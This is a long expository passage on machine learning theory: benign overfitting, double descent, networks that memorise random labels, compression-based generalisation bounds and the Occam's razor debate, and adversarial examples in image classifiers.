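Nakkiran's group also found that a well-chosen penalty could remove the peak in convolutional networks. But the group constructed a regression problem, with non-Gaussian predictors and noise that varies from case to case, in which more data can worsen predictions even with the best λ. In the model with many noisy measurements, Hastie and colleagues found that the best λ shrinks to zero when g is large, so the perfect fit is as good as any ridge regression.

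### When fitting the noise does little harm

Why would a perfect fit to noisy data ever be the best choice? Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, answer this for predictors with almost any pattern of correlations. They first replace the predictors with uncorrelated combinations, called principal directions, and list their variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. (These are variances, not ridge penalties.) They then use two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

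r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both measures equal m. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The noise then adds an amount to the error that is within constant factors of

s(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

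when k* is small compared with n. If it is not, the harm from the noise does not go away.

With the largest variance fixed, interpolation is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all approach zero as the sample grows. The condition on r₀ keeps the total variance small enough for the model to recover the signal. The condition on k* means only a few directions have high variance. The condition on R means the low-variance directions greatly outnumber the observations, so the noise can spread thinly across directions that hardly affect predictions.

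For example, with 1,000 observations, ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.0001, the total variance is 20, so r₀/n is 0.02. Here k* is 10 for any moderate value of the constant, so k*/n and n/R_{k*} are both 0.01. The uncorrelated predictors at g = 10 meet only part of the condition. Noise adds only 0.1 to their error, but r₀/n is 10, and the model loses nine tenths of the signal.

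The regularisation in this example comes from the 100,000 weak directions. They add about 10 to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ and very little to the others, which is almost exactly what a ridge penalty of 10 would do. The perfect fit therefore makes much the same predictions as a ridge regression on the ten strong directions. This is good evidence for the continuity view, because a familiar form of regularisation explains the predictions of a model that appears to overfit.

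The condition can be hard to meet. If there are infinitely many directions and the variance of the kth is fixed at 1/(k^α·ln^β(k + 1)), interpolation is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. Many more patterns of variances work when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample. The variances can even fall off very quickly if every predictor also contains a little independent noise.

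These results are for the perfect fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies other ways of measuring the size of the coefficients and recovers the condition of Bartlett and colleagues as a special case. It also shows that the predictors' variances do not always determine whether a perfect fit predicts well. For the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, results can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian predictors.

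### The forerunners of double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted minimum-norm regressions to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using randomly chosen wave-like functions of the pixels as predictors. The model could not classify new digits at all with 10,000 predictors, but with many more it did better than the best small model. In a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, error on new digits peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of an image and a possible digit. They also found a peak in error for random forests.

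Belkin's group explained the second descent by the size of the coefficients. A larger model has more sets of coefficients that fit the data perfectly, so the smallest set can be smaller. In a demonstration with ten data points, the size of the coefficients, adjusted for their number, fell from 695 with 40 predictors to 159 with 4,000. The group regards the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients as the simplest. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity in a single model to good generalisation.

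The quartic that passed through five readings in the first section had five coefficients, so it was exactly at the peak. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a Windows on Theory blog post, gives an example far past the peak, in which a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through every point and still follows the true curve closely.

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the pattern to 1989, when Vallet and two co-authors saw it while training minimum-norm classifiers on growing amounts of artificial data. Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that, in certain settings, performance improves on either side of the peak. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like Belkin's. Some of this early work also found methods with no peak, including linear support vector machines, which separate two classes by the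 widest possible gap.

So theory from before deep learning did predict the peak, but much of it appeared in physics journals, and statistics textbooks continued to present a single U-shaped curve. Belkin's group suggests that statisticians missed the pattern because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of predictors, or regularised their more flexible models. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) adds another reason, which is that statisticians often measured error by taking new readings at the old inputs, as in the table of polynomials in the first section. A model that interpolates predicts the old reading at each of these points, so its excess error there is exactly s however many coefficients it has, and this measure cannot show a second descent.

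### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues also argue that double descent in regression, trees and boosting never contradicted the classical curve, because the plots combine two ways of adding parameters. Belkin's forest experiment added them first by growing one tree until it could grow no further, then by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Growing larger trees while keeping their number fixed gives a U-shaped or steadily flattening error curve, while adding trees of a fixed size lowers the error without any rise. The peak occurs where the experiment switched from one method to the other, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

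In regression, the way parameters are added also changes at p = n, though less obviously. Up to that point, each new predictor adds a fitted coefficient. Once p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the predictors, which depend on X and not on the outcomes. Adding predictors then improves these combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. When Curth's group used fewer than n combinations and then added predictors, the error fell without first peaking at p = n. By alternating between adding combinations and adding predictors, they could create several peaks.

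They then looked for a single measure of complexity for all these methods. Each method predicts a new outcome as a weighted sum of the training outcomes, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, with weights that depend on the new case. They defined the effective number of parameters as n times the average, over the new cases, of w₁² + … + wₙ². For example, averaging the k nearest neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so the method has n/k effective parameters. When they plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

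We can test this claim on the earlier example. With fixed weights, noise of variance s gives a prediction a variance of s(w₁² + … + wₙ²), so the effective number is n times the variance in the earlier table, divided by s. For 100 observations, this gives:

| Coefficients | Effective parameters | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 3.5 |
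| 1,000 | 11 | 4.6 |

The effective number of parameters falls after the peak, as Curth's group claims, but the models with 50 and 200 coefficients both have 100 effective parameters and very different errors. Plotted against the effective number, the errors form a straight line for the models before the peak and a separate U for those after it. Neither has a second descent, but together they do not form the single classical curve. The effective number is also the variance in different units, so it necessarily tracks the part of the error that causes the peak. The argument shows that double descent does not refute the bias-variance trade-off. It is less useful for predicting a given model's error, which also depends on the bias.

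Curth's group deliberately left deep networks for future work. Widening a network seems to add parameters in only one way, but the same seemed true of adding coefficients to a regression, which turned out to involve more than one.

### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found peaks in test error across a variety of deep learning tasks, both as networks grew and as training went on for longer. To cover both cases, they defined a training procedure's effective model complexity, which is roughly the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. They conjectured that the peak comes when this number is close to the actual number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so one network can pass through the peak while it trains. They also identified conditions in which even quadrupling the training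 data made performance worse. Researchers have to find a deep network's effective complexity by experiment, whereas in regression a formula gives the location and height of the peak in advance.

Wilson thinks that regression and deep networks share one explanation. He uses effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in which the data determine the parameters. In a linear model and an 18-layer image network, he shows that it rises with the error to the peak and falls with it afterwards. Curth's group objects that such measures do not fall in linear regression once p exceeds n. A calculation supports the objection, at least for uncorrelated predictors on a fixed scale. The measure is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the eigenvalues λ of XᵀX, where α is a constant. When p exceeds n, only n eigenvalues are above zero, and these grow roughly in proportion to p, so the sum rises towards n. Wilson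 may still be right about deep networks, but this measure does not explain both cases.

More recent work points to the risk of relying on a single fitted model. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) derive an upper limit on a model's excess loss as a sum of four terms, one of which is the extra loss from using one best-fitting model rather than a Bayesian average over many plausible ones. To measure its effect, they trained five-layer networks of various widths on 50,000 small photographs, a fifth of which they had given random labels. Individual networks showed the usual peak in loss. They then approximated the Bayesian average by averaging the predictions of eight runs of a noisier training method, and the loss of these averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

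They then made all the labels random, so the best possible prediction was a 10% chance for each of the ten classes, which has a loss of 2.303. At one width near the peak, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659, while their averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303. The peak therefore came largely from individual networks assigning high probabilities to wrong classes.

The noisier method also included a penalty on large weights, so averaging may not explain the whole effect. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged ordinary networks. With a fifth of the labels random, the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak disappeared once they averaged 32 or more networks. With entirely random labels, a rise in loss remained when they averaged 16. Still, the overall result agrees with regression theory. A Bayesian who gives each coefficient a Gaussian prior with variance r/p, and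 averages over the plausible coefficients, gets exactly the ridge regression with the best penalty, λ = p·s/r.

Double descent may matter less when the dataset is very large. Belkin's group estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to perfectly fit ImageNet, a dataset of about a million photographs in a thousand classes. Many of the networks used on ImageNet had fewer parameters than that. The group concluded that the classical U-shaped curve is the better guide in such cases.

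Extremely wide networks have a more direct mathematical link to regression. Their weights may hardly change during training, and the network then behaves like a linear regression with a huge number of fixed predictors. Even then, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues does not strictly apply, because it assumes that the principal directions vary independently. But most useful networks change their weights a great deal and build their own predictors from the data. Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly change how a perfect fit behaves.

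## Image networks that can memorise random labels

A regression with more coefficients than observations can match any outcomes, even random ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image networks, which also have more parameters than training examples, can learn random labels for their training photographs almost perfectly. Neither the networks' design nor the way developers train them prevented this, although it had been reasonable to think that one of them would. When trained on the correct labels instead, the same networks recognised new photographs well. This undermined the usual statistical explanation of their success, that they could fit only a limited range of patterns. Wilson thinks that older theory explains it better, by a preference for simple solutions. Some philosophers doubt that simplicity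 explains much here.

### Training on random labels

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels held no pattern that would help classify new photographs. They kept the networks and training settings the same. The method is a variant of the randomisation test, in which statisticians shuffle the outcomes to see what a procedure finds when the outcomes are unrelated to the inputs.

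The experiments used four networks. AlexNet and a small version of Inception are convolutional, and the other two are plain networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The table gives the percentage of photographs each network classified correctly.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: new photographs, no regularisation | True labels: new photographs, with regularisation | Random labels: training photographs | Random labels: new photographs |
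|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1 | 81.2 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

With the true labels, every network also classified at least 99.8% of its training photographs correctly, so training accuracy was nearly the same in both experiments. With random labels, however, accuracy on new photographs fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. Random labels increased training time by only a small factor. The networks could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

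The regularisation in the table is weight decay, which penalises large weights much as ridge regression does, plus random cropping of the photographs for the convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95% of a set of random labels, and still learned 91% with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. But regularisation can still matter. With ImageNet's true labels, removing all of it raised the error on new photographs from 22% to 40%. AlexNet with weight decay also failed to learn CIFAR-10's random labels.

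Zhang and colleagues proved that one hidden layer and 2n + d weights are enough for a network to match any outcomes for n different examples of d numbers each. The network combines each example's d numbers into a position on a line, with no two examples at the same position. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below one example's position. It outputs how far an example lies above that threshold, or zero if the example lies below it. The leftmost example activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so we can set the output weights one at a time to get each outcome right. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

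### Capacity bounds and why they are empty here

Statisticians can guarantee that a single model chosen in advance will generalise by using the law of large numbers, because the model's error on a large random sample will be close to its error on new cases. A trained model needs a stronger guarantee, because training selects it for its low error on that very sample. The guarantee has to hold simultaneously for every model that training might have chosen, which becomes harder as the class of models becomes more flexible.

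The best-known measure of this flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because a line can split three points in every way if they are not all in a row, but no set of four points can be split in every way. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. Classifiers based on the curve sin(ax) have one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that if a class has a finite VC dimension v, then with high probability the generalisation gap of every model in the class is at most about a constant times √(v/n). The result assumes only that the training examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same source.

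A related measure, Rademacher complexity, is calculated in a way that closely resembles Zhang's experiment. We label each training example +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the model in the class that best matches these labels, and record the match on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The complexity is the average match over many sets of coin tosses. In the usual bound, the error on new cases is at most the training error, plus twice the complexity, plus a small extra term. If a class can match any labels, its complexity is 1 and the bound is at least 2, which gives no information because an error rate can never exceed 1.

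As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, training reached solutions that memorised the random labels, which rules out one possible defence, that training only ever reaches a simple part of the huge class of functions a network can represent. Another approach is to measure how much a trained model can change when we replace one training example. The standard version, uniform stability, does not depend on the labels, so it would give Inception the same guarantee in both experiments, although the generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones.

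Sterkenburg and colleagues also give an argument that covers any method that fits noisy data perfectly. If a share q of all labels is noise, even the best possible classifier disagrees with a share q of new labels. A classifier that fits perfectly has no training error, so its generalisation gap equals its error on new cases, which is at least q. With 10% noise, the gap is at least 10 percentage points, however many training examples there are. Capacity bounds shrink towards zero as the data grow, so none can apply to a method that keeps fitting noisy data perfectly.

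A classifier that can memorise random labels may still predict well. For example, its error might be 11% when the lowest possible error is 10%. This is consistent with the classical theorems, which cover only model classes of limited capacity, but it contradicts the common belief that a model outside those classes would probably generalise badly.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson points out that capacity bounds penalise a model for what it could fit, which encourages developers to rule solutions out. He recommends instead using "soft inductive biases", which make some solutions more likely than others but leave all of them possible. A convolutional network has a hard restriction, since it must use the same grid of weights at every position in the image. A developer could instead take a network without this restriction and penalise it for using different weights at different positions, which it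 could still do if that fitted the data better.

His simplest example is a polynomial of order 150. The computer chooses the coefficients to minimise

error on the data + w₀² + 2w₁² + 4w₂² + 8w₃² + …

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and the error carries a large weight. A coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. If the data lie near a straight line, the fitted curve is almost straight. If the data are pure noise, the model uses its higher terms and passes through every point. It can therefore memorise noise and also learn real patterns, like the networks in Zhang's experiment.

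Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had already reproduced the image experiment in 2020, using a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, and theirs gives higher probability to functions that produce similar outputs for similar inputs. It amounts to a regression with infinitely many predictors. When they fitted it to CIFAR-10 with more and more altered labels, it matched every training label, and its accuracy on new photographs declined gradually, as the networks' had. They also calculated the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigned to the training labels before being fitted to them. This fell as they altered more labels, both for the Gaussian process and for a deep network, so the marginal likelihood, unlike capacity, distinguishes real labels from random ones.

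Zhang's own paper contains some of the best evidence for Wilson's view. Zhang and colleagues fitted a similar model to the raw pixels, without regularisation, and its error on new photographs was 46%. The plain networks did slightly worse. When the researchers passed the photographs through 32,000 convolutional filters with random, untrained weights before fitting the model, the error fell to 17%, close to the 14% of Inception without regularisation. On this dataset, much of Inception's advantage over a plain network therefore seems to come from its convolutional structure, which a regression can also use.

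### A bound that counts bits

A preference for some solutions can also give a guarantee. Suppose that we can store a trained model in a file of K bits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The number of parameters does not appear. The code for turning models into files must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and no file may be the beginning of another.

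The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. The probability that its error on new cases exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). We allow a total probability δ that the bound fails for at least one model, and give each model with a K-bit file the share δ/2ᴷ. Because no file is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ/2ᴷ and solving for t gives the penalty in the bound. The guarantee then covers every model at once, including the one that training produced, and the penalty is smallest for models with short files. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one model to a distribution over good models, which can reduce the number of bits.

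CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images. A 10,000-bit file gives a penalty of about 0.26, so a network with no training errors would be wrong on at most 26% of new photographs. A penalty of 0.1 would require a file of about 1,400 bits, and once K passes roughly 144,000, the penalty exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Inception's weights take up about 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, so they would need to be compressed more than 360-fold before the bound could guarantee anything.

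The random-label experiment is a good test of this bound. Each random label carries log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so the labels for the whole training set carry 166,000 bits. Anyone with the photographs and the network's file could recover all the labels, so the file can hardly be shorter than that. This is above 144,000 bits, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a network that has memorised random labels, as it should. A much shorter file is possible for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues had written that no one had yet found a precise formal measure by which such enormous models are simple, and Wilson replies that compressed file size is one.

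### What the bounds guarantee in practice

The first bounds of this kind for large image networks were weak. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed trained networks and obtained bounds that were better than guessing but "far from tight". They noted that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error on ImageNet would get a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size they had managed. The formula above gives a penalty of 0.26 for a file of that size, and so a bound of 36% on test error, close to the network's 30%.

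Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found a better way to compress networks. They started from random weights and trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converted into changes to all the weights. They rounded these numbers to a few values and gave the most common values the shortest codes. Anyone who has the starting weights and the matrix can rebuild the network from the resulting short file.

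Wilson cites the researchers' best result for CIFAR-10, an error of at most 16.6% with 95% probability, as surprisingly tight. But to get it, they used some of the training photographs to decide which solutions count as simple. Without this step, the limit is 58.2%. The table gives both limits, in percent, for several sets of images.

| Images | Classes | Error from guessing | Limit with preferences set in advance | Limit with preferences fitted to part of the data |
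|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Lotfi and colleagues warn that the lower figures explain little. Fitting the preferences to part of the data already produces a good network, so the remaining photographs serve much like a test set, which can show that a network generalises but not why. The researchers consider the weaker limits more informative. Shuffling the pixels, which destroys the structure of a photograph, made these limits worse, and training the network on other images first improved them. The limits therefore change in the expected direction, though 58.2% is far above Inception's error of 11% to 14%.

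Language models need a different calculation because the words in a document are not independent of each other. If each document counts as one example, a model has hundreds of times more parameters than examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier bounds of this type required so much compression that the model performed very poorly. The paper instead counts each token, a word or piece of a word, as an example. It uses models from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at points in training where each had seen about 20 tokens per parameter.

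In a typical case, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each weight is rounded to three bits. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The training loss is about 2, or a typical probability of 14% for the correct token. The bound adds about 1.8, which lowers the guaranteed probability to about 2%. Random guessing would give 0.002%, so the bound is informative, but it is loose because the real generalisation gap is usually tiny. It also covers only new draws of the next token after passages from the training data, not whole new documents. The bound becomes tighter for larger models if the data grow in proportion, because larger models' losses vary less from token to token and rounding reduces their accuracy less.

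### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations like Wilson's are incomplete. In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a class is simple if it can fit few patterns. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem connects this kind of simplicity to a small generalisation gap, whatever the source of the data. The models in the class need not be simple themselves. A class of just two very complicated classifiers has a low capacity, and the theorem still applies to it.

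The new explanations rely on the simplicity of a single model, such as its smoothness, the size of its coefficients or the length of its description. The philosophers know of no theorem that connects these properties to good prediction without an assumption about the data. They argue that calling the properties "simplicity" makes this assumption look like an application of Occam's razor. Zhang's group had found a case where the size of the coefficients, measured by their norm, was misleading. When they preprocessed handwritten digits before fitting a minimum-norm model, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, yet the error on new digits halved.

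In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that the bound that counts bits is not the missing theorem it appears to be. The bound holds for any code chosen before seeing the data, and such a code can give its shortest file to any model. If we had given a one-bit file to a classifier full of arbitrary exceptions, and it then classified all 50,000 photographs correctly, the bound with δ = 0.05 would limit its error on new photographs to 0.6%. We could trust the classifier because we had singled it out in advance, not because it was simple in any ordinary sense.

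Wilson has a partial answer. Description lengths in two programming languages differ by no more than the length of a program that translates one into the other. He puts that length at kilobytes at most and considers it negligible beside datasets of terabytes, but it matters for CIFAR-10, where a two-kilobyte translator would by itself add a penalty of about 0.33.

### Ways to close the gap

The boldest way to justify preferring simple models is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen treats a preference for simpler laws of nature as a basic principle of reasoning with no deeper justification. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too strong as a general claim. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but they want an explanation of that success.

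People may also make their data simple. For CIFAR-10, researchers chose ten distinct categories and collected photographs that fit them. This explanation works less well for language models, whose training text comes from the internet with much less sorting.

A more modest approach is to study what is special about each kind of data. Batterman and Woodward argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Such an account might explain a lot about images but would not support a general rule. Teney and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This fits the evidence that decision trees did better than networks on tables with sudden jumps.

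Two other groups offer evidence that neural networks have a built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions. Mingard and colleagues (2025) argue for this bias in a paper that the philosophers discuss. Goldblum and colleagues (2024), on whose work Wilson relies, report the same bias and add that real data tend to have short descriptions too. Only a claim about the data, like this last one, could close the gap. Anyone who applies it to a new problem is still assuming that it holds there, but researchers can test it.

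Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the data are simple. Suppose there are a hundred classes of models, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best model is already in the 25th class, a method that favours simpler classes has a guarantee about twice as tight as one with no preference. If the best model is only in the last class, its guarantee is slightly looser. The preference therefore risks little and may bring a large gain. His argument covers methods that trade some fit for simplicity, and he leaves perfect fits to noisy data for later work.

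### Where this leaves the two sides

Wilson has shown that a model can generalise well even if it is able to memorise anything, and that this is not unique to deep networks. I think the philosophers go too far if they mean that no theorem connects a single model's description length to its generalisation gap. The bound connects the two, and anyone can measure the length of a file instead of assuming it. But they are right that the bound does not explain why networks trained on real photographs compress so well. It cannot, because it starts from the finished network, and the explanation must lie in the photographs and in how training searches for a solution.

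Wilson also claims that these bounds describe benign interpolation, but he has shown less here. Suppose that a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong. Recording which labels are wrong and what they are takes about 39,000 bits, so a network that fits them all needs a file at least about that long. The penalty is then at least 0.52, even if the network's real error is close to the best possible classifier's 10%. More data would not help, because the number of wrong labels grows in proportion. A sharper version of the bound, for models with no training errors, lowers the limit only to 42%. The bound can prove that such a network does better than guessing, but not that fitting the noise did little harm. For regression, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues can prove this, but only under detailed conditions on the predictors.

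The basic bound dates from the 1980s, so the theory Wilson relies on was available well before Zhang's 2016 experiments. But no one had used it to obtain an informative guarantee for a deep network until 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy published one for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups.

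## Image networks misled by changes too small to see

A network that does well on new photographs can still fail on deliberately altered ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different answer. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, the changes averaged about 0.0065. People could hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals, but AlexNet classified the published examples as ostriches. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group found them for every network and every image it tried.

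Changes made to mislead one network can also mislead another trained on different data. Researchers trained two networks on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits, then altered test digits to mislead one of them. Slightly enlarged versions of the same changes misled the other network 43% of the time, while random noise of the same size did so less than 3% of the time.

### Why a test set misses them

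Szegedy's group found adversarial examples hard to reconcile with the networks' low test error. But test error estimates the chance of a mistake on an image drawn at random, whereas people find adversarial examples by searching the images close to a given photograph for one the network gets wrong.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) define robust error as the chance that a random image has at least one misclassified image within a set distance of it. Robust error can be close to 100% even if the misclassified neighbours are so rare that no random sample would include one. The usual generalisation bounds do not cover it.

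Random noise rarely produces these neighbours. When Szegedy's group added so much noise to digits that people could hardly read them, the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes chosen to mislead the network reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were only about a sixteenth as large.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the problem to many small effects adding up. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. A full CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and someone changes every input by 0.01.

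If each change has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.0005 to the score, and the total shift is 3,072 × 0.0005, or about 1.5. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.0005, or about 0.03. In a logistic regression, the aligned changes could turn 68% confidence in the right class into 68% confidence in the wrong one, while random changes would typically move it by about half a percentage point. The chance that random signs would shift the score by 1 or more is less than one in 10²⁸⁰.

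The size of the effect depends heavily on the number of inputs. With the 46 variables of the pneumonia models, the same weights and changes could shift the score by at most 0.023. Weights may shrink as a model gains inputs, but even if they shrink enough to keep the effect of random noise constant, the effect of aligned changes still grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Aligned changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error to 99%. The changes were visible, but people could still easily read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89% of the digits altered to mislead it, with an average confidence of 98% in its wrong answers.

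Szegedy's group had already compared linear classifiers with networks on handwritten digits. The table's last column gives the typical change per pixel needed to make a classifier get every training image wrong.

| Classifier | Test error | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
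| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |

The networks were more accurate than the linear classifiers but about as easy to mislead as the weakly regularised one. Stronger regularisation made the linear classifiers harder to mislead but less accurate.

A model therefore needs only many inputs to have this weakness and doesn't have to be deep or large, which favours the continuity view. As Schmidt and colleagues note, researchers first studied the weakness in spam filters and malware detectors. The arithmetic was available long before 2013, but most people who worked on images learned of the problem only through an experiment.

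Goodfellow's group argued that deep networks, though not linear, come close because developers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit altered to mislead the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 85% of the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the group's argument. A network's response consists of many straight pieces, and it changed slope more often in adversarial directions than in random ones. This rules out exact linearity, but a response made of many short pieces can still rise fairly steadily overall.

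### Patterns that predict well but that people miss

Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but this does not explain why training should produce weights that respond to patterns people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns are useful for classifying images.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each of a picture's 3,072 inputs averages 0.01 above the overall mean in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent random variation of about 0.2. No one would notice so small a difference, and a single input identifies the class only 52% of the time. The sum of all the inputs identifies it 99.7% of the time, so training that rewards only accuracy would tend to favour the sum. But if every input is shifted by 0.02 towards the other class's mean, the sum is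 wrong 99.7% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the small change that most weakens the correlation. To find out whether networks rely on useful patterns that are not robust, they built a training set in which every label looked wrong. They started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, altered the photograph slightly so that the network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it as that class. A person might see a plain photograph of a dog labeled "frog". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

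| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed classes is the lowest, but it is the most informative. If every dog is labeled "frog" in training, a network that learned only what people see would call normal dogs frogs and get them all wrong. The actual network's correct answers must have come from learning the tiny alterations. Ilyas's group concluded that ordinary networks use patterns that predict well but that people do not perceive. Like the asthma rule, these patterns are real regularities that a model's users would not want it to rely on.

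In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the photographs to keep mainly the patterns used by a network that resists small changes. A network trained in the ordinary way on these photographs also resisted small changes fairly well. So the weakness depends partly on the data, not only on the network or how developers train it.

The patterns may not be completely invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. They did better than chance on most of the images.

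### Replies to Ilyas and colleagues

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces them. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each rebuilt the experiment with fixed classes and got it to work.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the alterations carried faint traces of visible patterns. He trained a linear classifier on the altured images using only robust patterns. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal photographs when the classes were random, so visible patterns explain part of the random-class result. Accuracy was only 6.8%, worse than guessing, when the classes were fixed, so visible patterns do not explain the more important fixed-class result.

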